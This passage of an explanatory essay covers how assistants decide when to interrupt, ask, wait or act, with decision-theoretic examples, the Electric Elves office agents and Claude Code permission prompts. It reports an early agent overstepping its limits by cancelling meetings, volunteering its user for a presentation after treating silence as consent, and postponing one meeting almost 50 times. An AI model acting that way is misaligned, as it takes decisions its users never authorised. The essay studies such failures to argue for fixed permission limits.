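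Horvitz and colleagues worked mainly on email, in a system they called Priorities. A related patent, *Methods for display, notification, and interaction with prioritized messages* (Horvitz and Jacobs, 2006), describes the main steps. A text classifier, like the one LookOut used to detect scheduling messages, gives each email a priority. The program then compares the expected loss from leaving the message unread with the expected cost of an alert at that moment.

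Suppose the classifier gives an email a 20% chance of being urgent. An urgent email loses 50 cents of its value for every minute it goes unread, and an ordinary one loses 1 cent. The expected loss is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 1, or 10.8 cents a minute. If the user will next check their inbox in 15 minutes, the expected loss from not alerting them is $1.62. The program should alert the user if an interruption costs them $1, but not if they are in a conversation and it costs them $3.

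These numbers are invented, but researchers do express such costs in dollars. *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption* (Achlioptas and Horvitz, 2005) explains that researchers asked people what they would pay to avoid an alert in a given situation, or to avoid a longer delay in seeing a given kind of message. This puts distraction and lateness on a common scale, which they otherwise lack. The method has the same weakness as asking doctors for their treatment thresholds, since what people say may not match what they choose.

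### Finding out how busy someone is

People can't keep telling the computer the cost of interrupting them, because it changes from minute to minute. Horvitz's group tried several ways of getting this information with less effort from the user.

In one study, which Achlioptas and Horvitz later reanalysed, researchers filmed two Microsoft employees in their offices for five hours each. The employees then watched the recordings and labelled every stretch as having a low, medium or high cost of interruption. They had already put a price on each level. The researchers used these labels to train models that estimated the cost from the programs in use, the calendar, and sound and video from the office.

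BusyBody, which Horvitz, Koch and Apacible presented in 2004, collected its labels by occasionally asking users how busy they were as they worked. This spared them from watching five hours of video of themselves working, which few people would do to improve their notifications. The system learned to predict users' answers from their activity, so that it could later estimate the cost of an alert without asking. But the questions are interruptions too, and if people ignore them when they are busiest, the system will have few examples of the moments when an alert would do most harm.

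A third system, which routed telephone calls, had users write the rules themselves. They could define "busy" by combining conditions, such as a particular program being active during a conversation in the office. This took little effort and needed no training data, but such a rule can't distinguish someone who is writing in a word processor from someone who has merely left it open.

### Holding an alert for a limited time

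The telephone system's records also provide evidence that busy spells are usually short. Achlioptas and Horvitz examined three working days of records for 113 users and found 4,803 busy spells, which lasted 43 seconds on average. The great majority ended within one or two minutes.

Under a policy called bounded deferral, if the user is busy when an alert arrives, the software holds it until the user becomes free or a deadline passes. In *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani describe the aim as less disruption in return for a limited delay.

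The average delay is likely to be somewhat longer than half the average spell of high cost, because long spells take up more of the day than short ones and so more alerts arrive during them. For the two employees on video, whose spells lasted 21 and 202 seconds on average, Achlioptas and Horvitz put the average wait for an alert at 11 and 101 seconds. These figures are half the average spell, which would be right if every spell were the same length. For the 113 telephone users, the reported average of 43 seconds and standard deviation of 52 seconds imply an average wait of about 53 seconds, which is still short for almost any email.

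To choose the deadline, let c be the cost of interrupting a busy user, f(t) the loss from seeing the message t minutes late, and g(t) the probability that the user is still busy after t minutes. The expected cost of a deadline at t is:

W(t) = g(t) × [c + f(t)] + ∫₀ᵗ f(s) × [−g′(s)] ds

The first part covers a user who is still busy at the deadline and suffers both the interruption and the full delay. The integral covers a user who becomes free earlier, at time s, and suffers only the delay up to then. The formula assumes that an alert does not disrupt a free user.

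Suppose busy users take one minute on average to become free, and their chance of becoming free in the next second is always the same. The probability that they are still busy is then 0.37 after one minute, 0.14 after two and 0.05 after three. A message arrives about a meeting that has moved to another building, and the user must see it within two minutes to get there on time. An interruption costs $1, each minute of delay costs 5 cents, and being late for the meeting costs $10.

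| Policy | Expected cost of interrupting | Expected cost of delay | Expected cost of being late | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert now | $1.00 | $0 | $0 | $1.00 |
| Wait up to 1 minute | $0.37 | $0.03 | $0 | $0.40 |
| Wait up to 2 minutes | $0.14 | $0.04 | $0 | $0.18 |
| Wait up to 3 minutes | $0.05 | $0.05 | $1.35 | $1.45 |
| Wait until the user is free | $0 | $0.05 | $1.35 | $1.40 |

The software should wait up to two minutes, which results in less than a fifth of the loss from alerting the user immediately. A three-minute deadline is worse than no deadline, because a user who is still busy by then is already late and the alert only adds an interruption.

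Without the meeting, the message loses only 5 cents of value a minute, and a deadline no longer helps. If the user is still busy after a minute, the expected remaining wait is the same as it was at the start, so the best choice is also the same. The software should alert the user at once if the message loses more than $1 a minute, and otherwise wait until they are free, however long that takes. Achlioptas and Horvitz derive a more general version of this result. If the chance of becoming free is constant, a deadline helps only when the cost of delay rises slowly at first and then sharply, as it does before a meeting.

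In real busy spells, the chance of becoming free may not be constant. If it were, the standard deviation of the spells' lengths would equal their average, but in the telephone data it was about a fifth larger. This may be because the data combine people with very different habits, like the two on video. It may also be because a person who has already been busy for several minutes is likely to be in the middle of something long. In that case, a deadline could be useful even for a message that loses value steadily, since every minute of waiting makes a long wait more likely. In Achlioptas and Horvitz's analysis, the software sets the deadline once, when the alert arrives, but they were already working on policies that took account of how long the user had been busy.

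Their data show how long people met their own definition of "busy", but not whether they were glad to get an alert just after they stopped meeting it. Someone whose definition mentioned only the word processor would count as free when they left a document for a few seconds to look up a word.

### Programming assistants that step in unasked

Language models have revived the question of timing, because they can offer help with almost anything at almost any moment. For *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025) built a programming assistant called Codellaborator to find out when programmers would accept help. It used a 2023 version of GPT-4 and could send messages or edit the code without being asked.

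Six events in the code editor could trigger the assistant. The researchers chose them based on earlier findings about interruption, including the idea that people mind interruptions less between steps of a task. After each event, the language model used the code and cursor position to determine whether to do anything. If the user ignored an offer made because they were idle or had selected some code, the assistant waited longer before making another offer for the same reason.

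Eighteen computer science students each wrote three small Python programs, using a different version of the assistant each time. The first version responded only to requests, including those written as comments in the code. The second also acted on its own. The third added a moving cursor and a short status message to show users what it was doing, and let them hold separate conversations about particular lines.

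Pu and colleagues counted 398 interventions. The students engaged with 53.3% of them, for example by replying or using the code. They ignored or didn't notice 34.7%. The other 12.1% were disruptions, in which a student turned to look at what the assistant had done, found it unhelpful and dismissed or reversed it.

| What the programmer did | Why the assistant stepped in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted more than one line | A step seemed complete | Students engaged with 73% of interventions, the highest share |
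| Ran the program | A step seemed complete | 102 interventions; students engaged with 67% |
| Finished a block of code | A step seemed complete | 107 interventions; students ignored about half |
| Wrote a comment and began a new line | The comment might be a request | 78 interventions; students engaged with 69%, but some had meant the comment as a note to themselves |
| Kept code selected for 15 seconds | The selection might be a request | Often misread students who select code to help them concentrate on it |
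| Did nothing for 30 seconds | The programmer might have attention to spare, or be stuck | Students were often thinking hard and preferred to ask for help themselves |

The assistant did best after the student had pasted code or run the program, when there was something new to comment on. Finishing a block of code also ends a step, but many messages sent then only acknowledged the code and asked whether the student needed anything else, so they were of little use despite the good timing. A more recent model might have offered more substantial comments or sent no message when it had none.

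The result for idleness also matters for older systems such as Lumière, whose designers treated a sudden pause as evidence that a user might need help. The students did sometimes stop because they were stuck, but they wanted to work on the problem themselves first. A pause can raise both the probability that someone needs help and the cost of interrupting them, so software that treats it only as a sign of need will choose bad moments to interrupt.

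The 53.3% may overstate how much of the help was useful, because a reply counted as engagement even if the student gained nothing from the exchange.

Pu and colleagues report that students were most often disrupted while writing code they had already planned, which they take as a sign that people want control during detailed work. The numbers are less clear. This stage accounted for 33% of disruptions but 38% of all exchanges with the assistant, so it had slightly less than its share. Debugging stands out more, with 26% of exchanges and only 7% of disruptions. (The exchanges include those that students began themselves, so the comparison is rough.)

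The students took nearly 17 minutes on average to complete the tasks, and they were not significantly faster when the assistant stepped in unasked. But they spent about 19 seconds on each of its responses, compared with 34 when it only answered requests. The researchers suggest that help was easier to use when it arrived at the relevant moment, but the difference may also be partly because short acknowledgements are quick to read.

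On a scale from 1 to 7, the students rated disruption at 1.6 for the version that waited for requests, 4.6 for the one that stepped in without showing what it was doing, and 3.8 for the one with the visible cursor. The last two ratings don't differ significantly, so the evidence that the cursor helped comes mainly from the interviews. Four students found the cursor distracting.

Some students also lost track of their own code. Half came to rely on the assistant to write it while they reviewed it. One noticed "paying less attention to what exactly was being written", and others worried about maintaining or extending a program they no longer fully understood. Good timing doesn't prevent this, because a programmer can welcome a suggestion and still be worse off the following week, when they have to change code they never really read. In Horvitz's terms, this loss of understanding lowers the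 utility of help the user wanted, which an estimate of interruption cost leaves out.

### Detecting when someone is struggling

Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026), in *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, had more success offering people help at the moment they got stuck. They studied online general-knowledge surveys, with questions such as how a turbocharger works. In earlier research, often fewer than 10% of respondents used a survey's optional explanations, so waiting for people to ask would leave most without help.

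The system measured mouse movements and the skin's electrical conductance, which changes with arousal. A separate model trained for each respondent used these signals to estimate whether that person needed help with the current question. If the estimate passed a threshold that the system kept adjusting, a language model offered to explain the question's wording.

Each of the 32 participants tried three versions of the system. One adjusted the threshold for offering help to fit the person's apparent state, one adjusted it in the wrong direction, and one adjusted it at random. With the first version, participants answered 62% of questions correctly, up from 41%, and the system missed 22.9% of the times they needed help, down from 50.9%. Participants also accepted its offers more often and rated it as more efficient, dependable and benevolent.

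These are large effects for a change in timing, but the comparison was only with weak alternatives. Both other versions had badly set thresholds, and the study did not include a simple rule such as offering help after 30 seconds. A system can also miss fewer cases by offering help more often, so the fall from 50.9% to 22.9% does not by itself show that the timing was better.

Interrupting someone who is stuck can do more harm during programming than during a survey, which may be why the survey and the programming study seem to disagree about offering help. Someone who can't understand a survey question has no other task to lose track of, and an explanation lets them continue. A programmer staring at the screen may be partway through working out a solution and could lose track of it if interrupted.

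### Cost models and simpler rules

These studies support the rule that software should wait until the user has finished a step, although none of them compared a simple rule with a cost model on the same users. The researchers who tested the rule in 2004 needed only an observer who could recognise the end of a step, and Codellaborator did well by reacting when students ran their programs. Waiting for a pause is a worse rule, at least in programming, because people also stop typing to think.

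For most messages, a system like BusyBody could make large errors in estimating the cost of an interruption without changing the decision. In the earlier example, a message that loses 5 cents a minute should wait for a busy user to become free unless interrupting them costs less than 5 cents, so the decision is the same whether the true cost is 50 cents or $5.

The simple rule works badly when a message is urgent. Suppose the software always waits up to two minutes, but the user has to leave for the meeting within 30 seconds. There is a 61% chance that they will still be busy when it is time to go, and the expected cost of the rule is $6.24. If the software waited at most 30 seconds, the expected cost would be 63 cents. To avoid this mistake, the software needs to estimate how quickly the message loses its value, which Priorities was designed to infer from the text. Measuring the user's concentration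 more precisely would not help.

The filter that Mozannar and colleagues designed for Copilot is the closest thing to evidence that a cost model can improve on a timing rule. Copilot already waited for programmers to stop typing. The filter kept that rule and could still have removed many of the suggestions that programmers went on to reject. Codellaborator could have used a similar filter to hold back the messages that students ignored after finishing a block of code.

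## Decisions spread over time: waiting, handing over control and taking it back

Delaying an alert until the user is free protects their concentration. Delaying an offer of help also gives the user time to show what they want. Someone who has just read the email about Thursday might start typing "Thursday's fine" or "I'm away that day". LookOut's decision rule doesn't account for this benefit, because it compares acting and asking with doing nothing, as if the software could not act or ask later.

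### What waiting is worth

In the Thursday example, at a goal probability of 0.5, asking has an expected utility of 0.775, doing nothing 0.6 and creating the appointment 0.5. Suppose the software can also wait a few seconds. Whichever goal the user has, there is a 60% chance that their reply will have made it clear by then. Waiting reduces utility by 0.05, because late help is worth a little less.

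If the goal becomes clear, the software does the right thing, for an average utility of 0.95. If it doesn't, the probability is still 0.5. Suppose it is then too late to ask, so the software's best choice is to do nothing. The expected utility of waiting is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.76, slightly less than that of asking now. But if the user is busy and a needless question lowers utility by a further 0.2, the expected utility of asking falls to 0.675 and waiting is better.

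The software can often still ask after waiting. An unclear reply then leaves it with an option worth 0.775 instead of 0.6, which raises the value of waiting to 0.83. Waiting first is then better than asking immediately, even when the user has time for a question.

| Situation | Ask now | Wait, with no chance to ask later | Wait, then ask if still unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user has time for a question | 0.775 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
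| The user is busy, now and later | 0.675 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

Economists call this kind of gain "option value", meaning that a choice is worth more if it leaves other good choices open. Software that ignores option value will ask questions that the user was about to answer anyway.

The standard tool for planning such sequences is a Markov decision process, or MDP. A designer lists the possible states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward or penalty for each step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and the action taken, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters. The solution is a policy, which gives the best action for every state.

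A program can find the policy by working backwards. In the example, if the user has time and the software has no chances left to wait, it should ask, which has a value of 0.775. With one chance to wait, the value is 0.83. With two chances, it is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.83 − 0.05, or about 0.85. If the chances never ran out, the value would level off at 0.87 and the software would never need to ask. In practice the chances do end, for example when the user closes the message.

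In an ordinary MDP, the program can observe the current state. Software can't observe a user's goal, so the Thursday example is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. The program keeps a probability for each possible hidden state, updates these probabilities after every observation, as Lumière did with mouse movements, and uses them to choose its actions. POMDPs are much harder to solve, because the policy has to cover every combination of probabilities instead of a list of states.

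### Electric Elves and the meeting that moved 50 times

In 2000 a research group at the University of Southern California gave software this kind of choice over the group's meetings. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) describes the system, Electric Elves. Each member had a program called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. It could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user to give a presentation. It tracked the user's location, partly by GPS.

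Friday's hardest decision was whether its user would make it to a meeting on time. The user was usually the better judge, but might not see Friday's question while colleagues were waiting in the meeting room. LookOut's task was easier because a user who ignored its questions kept nobody else waiting. Scerri and colleagues point out that Horvitz's calculation doesn't account for a late or missing answer.

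The first version of Friday learned from examples. It recorded about a dozen facts about each situation, asked the user what to do, and asked whether it should make such decisions itself in future. From the answers it built two decision trees, which are branching series of tests. One chose an action and the other chose whether to consult the user. At first, Friday waited indefinitely for a reply while people gathered for the meeting. The researchers then added a limit of five minutes, after which Friday decided alone. When they ran this version around the clock, it made some dramatic mistakes:

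- It cancelled Tambe's meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its examples.
- It cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to choose.
- It postponed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- It volunteered Tambe for a presentation that he didn't want to give, again after the time limit had passed.

A single time limit worked badly for this group. People took an average of five minutes to answer a question on their workstation, but an hour on a handheld computer. If the chance of a reply is the same from one minute to the next, as the researchers assumed, 37% of workstation questions and 92% of handheld ones would still be unanswered after five minutes. Friday would therefore nearly always decide for a user who was out of the office, in cases it had already classed as the user's to decide.

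### Planning when to take control back

The researchers replaced the trees with planned sequences, which they call transfer-of-control strategies. In their notation, H(5)A means that Friday asks the human and decides for itself if there is no reply within five minutes. D stands for an action that buys time, such as postponing the meeting by 15 minutes. In the strategy HDHA, Friday asks, postpones the meeting to give the human longer to answer, and decides only if there is still no reply.

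If the user's decision would have quality Q_H and Friday's would have quality Q_A, asking and then taking control back at time T has an expected utility of:

EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [Q_H − W(t)] dt + S(T) × [Q_A − W(T)]

Here P(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, S(T) is the probability that the user has not replied by T, and W(t) is the loss to everyone else from having no decision until t. The integral covers replies that arrive in time, and the last term covers Friday's decision.

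Friday should take control back once the expected loss from waiting longer exceeds the benefit of having the user decide. As with delayed alerts, a deadline doesn't help if the chance of a reply stays constant and the loss from waiting grows at a steady rate. A deadline makes sense for meetings because the loss grows faster the longer people sit in the room. Extra time helps most when the user is moderately likely to reply, because a user who is about to answer doesn't need it and one who is very unlikely to answer won't use it.

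Friday chose among these strategies using an MDP with 2,800 states for each meeting. Each state combined factors such as the user's location, the time left, and whether the user had replied. Friday could ask, wait, postpone, cancel, or announce whether its user would attend. The MDP penalized contacting the user, rescheduling, and keeping colleagues waiting. Users could also forbid particular actions, and some ruled out moving meetings to lunchtime.

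Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of the delays on its own. Members sent very few emails about late meetings, and they ordered lunch through Friday so often that the owner of a local Subway noted that "more and more computers are getting to order food". Scerri and colleagues report that none of the earlier disasters happened again. The remaining errors were typically small, such as asking the user a few minutes too early.

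These results show that a planner can run for months in a real office without serious trouble, but they don't show what the planning contributed. The researchers were among the users, there was no comparison group, and nobody scored how many of Friday's decisions were right. Some of the repairs needed no planning. The new version set a high penalty for wrongly cancelling a meeting, which Horvitz's one-shot rule could have done too, and it banned a fourth postponement. Planning mattered more when the user didn't reply, because Friday could postpone the meeting and keep trying to reach them instead of guessing.

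The planner turned out to be unnecessary for choosing presenters. The costs and the pattern of volunteers hardly changed from one week to the next, so the same strategy was always best. The researchers replaced the MDP with three lines of code, which closed the bidding within a few hours of when the planner would have.

Meetings varied more, and the costs did not always affect Friday's behaviour in an obvious way. Friday asked most often when rescheduling had a moderate cost. When the cost was low, a mistake mattered little and Friday could postpone on its own. When it was very high, Friday could rule out postponing. As a designer raises the cost of an error, the software may therefore ask more questions at first and then fewer.

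### Helping before the goal is certain

Friday's decisions concerned one meeting at a time. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014; first presented in 2007) studied an assistant that can help at every step of a task while the user pursues one of many possible goals. The assistant sees everything except the goal. It takes turns with the user and can pass if no help seems worthwhile.

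After each user action, the assistant uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each possible goal. The update requires π(a|s,g), the probability that someone with goal g would take action a in situation s. The assistant initially sets π by assuming that people usually choose actions close to the best ones for their goal, then adjusts it to the habits of the person it is helping.

Fern and colleagues proved that finding the best policy is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among problems for which nobody knows an efficient general method. They therefore used approximations. The main one works out how good each action would be if the goal were known, and averages over the goals:

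H(a) = Σ P(g) × Q_g(a)

Here Q_g(a) is the value of doing a now and giving the best possible help with goal g from then on. The method assumes that all doubt about the goal will vanish after one step. In the Thursday example, an assistant using it would value waiting at 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 instead of 0.83. Such an assistant has no reason to ask a question, because the method always assumes it will learn the answer without asking. Fern and colleagues acknowledge that the method assigns no value to gathering information, and they did not test asking questions. They argue that people's first few actions often reveal the goal anyway.

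They could guarantee good results for a simpler version of the problem, in which wrong help does no harm and the user always accepts useful help. The assistant offers the action most likely to suit the user's goal, given the goals that are still possible. If the probability that it suits is at least half, a refusal rules out all the goals it suits. If the probability is less than half, any action the user takes instead also suits less than half of the possible goals, weighted by probability, and seeing that action rules out the rest. At most half the probability therefore remains after each wrong offer, so with 1,000 equally likely goals the assistant can make at most nine wrong offers. The assumption that wrong help does no harm is optimistic, since the interruption studies show that even an offer people can ignore may distract them.

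Twelve computer science students tried the assistant in two games. In one, they crossed a grid of 49 squares to fetch items such as wood or gold, and had to open a door to leave each square. The assistant tried to open the right door first. It saved 51% to 55% of the students' actions, depending on the approximation. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%. In the other game, students cooked one of eight recipes while the assistant fetched, mixed and heated ingredients. It saved 54% to 64% of their actions. The researchers did not let it pour anything into the bowl, because nobody could undo that.

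They compared these numbers with the fewest actions a person would need without help. People rarely play perfectly, so this probably understates how many actions the help saved. But they counted actions, not time or annoyance, so their figures leave out any delay while a student worked out why a door had opened.

Looking further ahead made less difference. In simulations of the door game, searching several steps ahead raised the saving from 54% to 62%, but each decision took 2.6 seconds instead of 0.03. In the cooking game, it brought no significant improvement.

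Fern and colleagues also tested the method on 810 real requests to open or save a file, with a simulated user who accepted any suggestion that shortened the route to the right folder. The simulated user needed an average of 2.6 clicks with Windows' default, 1.37 with an existing folder predictor, and 1.23 with the new assistant, which revised its suggestions each time the user passed them over and also considered folders the user had never opened. Most of the improvement over Windows therefore came from predicting the folder once. Revising the suggestions alone lowered the existing predictor's average to 1.34 clicks, and considering every folder alone lowered it to 1.32.

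Averaging over goals also helps an assistant avoid committing to one goal too early, as *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) demonstrates with an assistant that follows spoken-style instructions in a game of doors, keys and gems. The quickest plan for the most likely goal sometimes makes another goal unreachable, for instance by using up a key. An assistant that picks one goal at random, in proportion to its probability, may follow such a plan, while one that averages will choose a step that keeps both likely goals within reach. The averaging assistant did worse in one problem where its estimates of the goal were wrong, because it acted on them consistently, while the random assistant sometimes helped by luck.

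### When the user knows that the assistant is learning

Fern and colleagues assumed that users don't take the assistant into account when they act, but users of Electric Elves did. Some preferred to arrive at meetings a minute or two early, in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) treats this as part of the problem. In what researchers now call an assistance game, the person and the machine both try to achieve what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains that the person may accept a worse immediate result if it gives the machine more information. In the door game, a player might take a slightly longer route that makes sense only for someone fetching wood, so that the assistant opens the right doors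 from then on.

The assistant then has to interpret actions differently. As *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains, what it should learn from an action depends on the person's whole policy, including what they would have done if they had wanted something else. Suppose one user always opens the calendar when she wants an appointment, because she knows that the software will notice and fill in the details. If she leaves it closed, she almost certainly doesn't want one. If a user who has never noticed the feature leaves the calendar closed, that is much weaker evidence. An assistant that assumes everyone is signalling deliberately will misread people who are just doing their work.

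Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that finding the best policies for the person and the machine amounts to solving a POMDP, so it remains computationally difficult. *More Than Irrational* (2025) adds the user's state of mind to what the assistant must estimate, and still describes the size of the resulting problem as a major obstacle.

### Silence as an option for language-model agents

Tang and colleagues set out a version of this problem for language-model agents. At each moment, the agent can stay silent, ask, assist or act, choosing only among actions the user has authorised. Assisting means offering something the user can reject, such as a draft, while acting means using tools to change something. The hidden state includes the user's goals, how urgently they need help, how easily they can be interrupted, and the long-term results they would endorse.

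The agent compares the best intervention with silence:

Δ = max Q(a) − Q(silent)

The maximum is taken over every action except silence. Q(a) is the expected total value of doing a now and choosing as well as possible afterwards, and the agent should intervene only if Δ is positive. In the Thursday example, if the software can wait once and then ask, Q(ask) is 0.775 and Q(silent) is 0.83, so Δ is −0.055 and the software should stay silent for now. A designer who treated silence as permanent and valued it at 0.6 would calculate Δ as 0.175 and have the software ask at once.

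Q also includes the later effects of intervening. A question may make the user less willing to answer the next one, and an unwanted edit may force them to repair a document they were about to finish. In a task with hundreds of steps, these effects could matter more than the immediate annoyance.

Tang and colleagues offer the model as a way to analyse agents and do not assume that existing systems solve it. To make decisions with it, a developer would have to estimate several things that were assumed in the Thursday example.

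| What the developer must estimate | In the Thursday example | Why it is difficult |
|---|---|---|
| What the user wants, and how easily they can be interrupted | A goal probability of 0.5, and whether the user is busy | The same clue, such as a pause, can indicate both a need for help and deep concentration |
| What the agent will learn by waiting | A 60% chance that the reply makes the goal clear | It requires records of moments when the agent could have stepped in but held back |
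| What a delay costs | 0.05 | It may be tiny for one message and large for the next |
| How good the help will be | A utility of 1 for a wanted appointment | It depends on how well the model does this particular task |
| How to weigh mistakes, interruptions, questions, loss of privacy and long-term benefits | The utilities of the outcomes | They have no common unit |

The records needed for the second row are scarce. Tang and colleagues note that many experiments on proactive dialogue start when it is already the software's turn to speak. A system trained on such data can learn what to say, but not whether to speak at all.

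The developer also has to decide how much less a later result counts than an immediate one. Tang and colleagues multiply the value of each outcome by a discount factor for every step that passes before it happens. A factor of 0.99 halves the value of an outcome after 69 steps, which is about a minute for an agent that decides every second and more than two months for one that decides once a day.

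Not all of these estimates have to be precise. Waiting once and then asking if necessary is better than asking now if:

chance that the goal becomes clear × (0.95 − value of asking now) > cost of waiting

With a waiting cost of 0.05, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of a clear reply is above 29% when the user has time for a question, or 18% when they are busy. So a developer who knows that replies usually settle the matter doesn't need to know whether "usually" means 50% or 80%. An error in the waiting cost would matter more. With a 60% chance of a clear reply and a user who has time, asking at once is better if waiting costs more than 0.105, as it easily could when colleagues are already sitting in the meeting room.

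## Limiting the harm of wrong guesses: partial help, undo and permission

Designers can improve the software's estimates of what users want and how busy they are only up to a point, but they can also make wrong guesses less harmful. An unwanted appointment that the user can delete with one click is a smaller mistake than an invitation already sent to ten colleagues, even if the software was equally confident in both cases. Measures like an undo button change the utilities in Horvitz's calculation but not the goal probability.

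### Doing less when unsure

Horvitz had LookOut show a whole week when it couldn't find a definite day, because doing less, but correctly, still brings the user closer to their goal and saves them from undoing a mistake.

Suppose the user wants an appointment, and LookOut's best guess is Thursday, with probability 0.5. An appointment on the right day has a utility of 1, and one on the wrong day has a utility of 0.2, because the user has to notice the mistake and move the appointment. Showing the whole week has a utility of 0.7 whichever day the sender meant. Filling in Thursday has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, so LookOut should show the week. It should fill in Thursday only if the probability of Thursday is above 0.625.

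Even when LookOut acted, nothing entered the calendar until the user saved the draft. Many of today's agents can send the invitation themselves, so the same wrong guess does more harm.

LookOut's talking character also withdrew if the user ignored it, which made needless questions less annoying. In the running example, if this raises u(D,¬G) from 0.7 to 0.8, the asking range widens from 0.27–0.82 to 0.15–0.84. Each question bothers the user less, but the software asks more often, so total annoyance may not fall.

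Withdrawing limits the harm only if the software treats silence as a refusal. The early version of Friday, the Electric Elves assistant, took silence as consent when it volunteered its user for a presentation.

### What undo does to the thresholds

If the user can easily undo an unwanted appointment, its utility in the running example might rise from 0 to 0.6. The harm of unwanted help then falls from 0.9 to 0.3, and the action threshold falls from 0.56 to 0.30. If the error is irreversible and has a utility of −9, the harm is 9.9 and the threshold rises to 0.93.

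Undo also affects how often the software should ask.

| If the action is unwanted | u(A,¬G) | Act above, if the software cannot ask | Ask between | Act above, if it can ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user can undo it easily | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.27 and 0.40 | 0.40 |
| The user has to clear it up by hand | 0 | 0.56 | 0.27 and 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Nobody can undo it | −9 | 0.93 | 0.27 and 0.98 | 0.98 |

A good undo button therefore lets software skip most of the questions it would otherwise ask the user. At a goal probability of 0.6, software should ask before acting only if it can't reverse the action.

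These figures assume that the user notices the mistake. Suppose the user overlooks one unwanted appointment in ten and each time turns down a real meeting because the slot looks taken, an outcome with a utility of −3. The average utility of an unwanted appointment is then 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.24, and the threshold for acting when the software cannot ask rises from 0.30 to 0.49. Undo is therefore more useful when the software clearly reports what it has done.

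Tang and colleagues warn that a reversible action still has drawbacks. They recommend showing users a preview of an action and the extent of its effects, keeping a log from which users can undo it, and letting a person take over. They also recommend designing actions so that repeating one by accident has no further effect.

Most of what agents do today seems to be reversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls, which are single steps such as running a command or sending a message. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. Anthropic's own model, Claude, made these classifications, and researchers couldn't inspect the underlying data for privacy reasons. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where programmers routinely keep old versions of their files, so the irreversible share may be higher in other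 work. Even at 0.8%, an agent that takes 200 steps would take one or two irreversible ones on average.

### Why permission should be a fixed limit

An assistant might be almost certain that its user wants a client dinner cancelled, even though the user has never authorised it to cancel anything. One way to handle this is to subtract a penalty from the utility of every unauthorised action.

Suppose the penalty for cancelling someone else's meeting is 10. The software will not cancel the meeting to free a room for a chat worth 1, but it will if it estimates that the room would make possible a sales presentation worth 15. With a penalty of 100, it would still cancel the meeting for an estimated benefit above 100. A penalty so high that no benefit could outweigh it would amount to a fixed limit.

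The software also estimates the benefit itself. When it compares hundreds of possible actions, those whose estimated benefit exceeds the penalty tend to be the ones it has overestimated most. A penalty is therefore weakest when the software is badly wrong and the user most needs protection.

Tang and colleagues therefore keep permission out of the utilities. Their model has a "permission ledger", a record of which actions the user has authorised, on what, for what purpose and until when. Only a verified decision by the user to give, change or withdraw consent can alter it, and accepting a suggestion doesn't count as such a decision. If a user approved cancelling last week's dinner, the software may infer that she would probably approve cancelling this week's, but it still has to ask her.

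They then add a cap on the probability of severe loss. An action a is admissible if it is in the permitted set and:

Pr[L(s,a) > H] ≤ ε

Here s is the true situation, for which the software has only probabilities, and L(s,a) is the loss that action a would cause in that situation. A loss above H is unacceptable, and ε is the largest acceptable chance of such a loss. The software compares expected utilities only among the actions that pass both tests. Doing nothing is always allowed, and asking for permission can be allowed when acting is not.

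The cap can change a decision even when the user has given permission. In the earlier example, the software assigned a 98% probability to "cancel Thursday" meaning a client dinner, and cancelling the dinner by mistake would do harm of 27. Suppose the user can't be reached and a correct cancellation has the usual benefit of 0.7. The action threshold is 27/27.7, or about 0.975, so cancelling the dinner has the higher expected utility. But if H is 10 and ε is 1%, the cap forbids cancelling, because the chance of a loss greater than 10 is 2%.

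An agent with badly calibrated probabilities can still check whether an action is in the ledger, but it will misapply the cap, which uses those probabilities. The cap also applies to each action separately. If an agent took 100 independent actions, each with a 1% chance of severe loss, the chance of at least one severe loss would be 63%. The whole-task budgets set by Tang and colleagues cover interruption, questions and privacy, so a long task would also need a limit on the total risk of severe loss.

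Fixed limits sometimes forbid an action the user would have welcomed. An assistant without authority to spend money can't rebook a cancelled flight while its user is asleep, even if the last seat is about to be sold. The user can reduce this problem by giving limited authority in advance, for example to spend up to $500 on changes to existing bookings. Tang and colleagues suggest separate levels of permission for reading, drafting, making reversible changes, communicating with other people and making irreversible commitments.

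### Approval fatigue

Strict limits may still produce constant requests for approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked before every file change and command it ran on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this a safe default but acknowledges that it prevented users from starting a large task and walking away.

Claude Code users approved nearly all permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an approval rate of 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had also written a rule allowing some commands to run without a prompt, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

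A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading permission requests, because most requests are probably harmless. To test more directly whether people read them, Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run.

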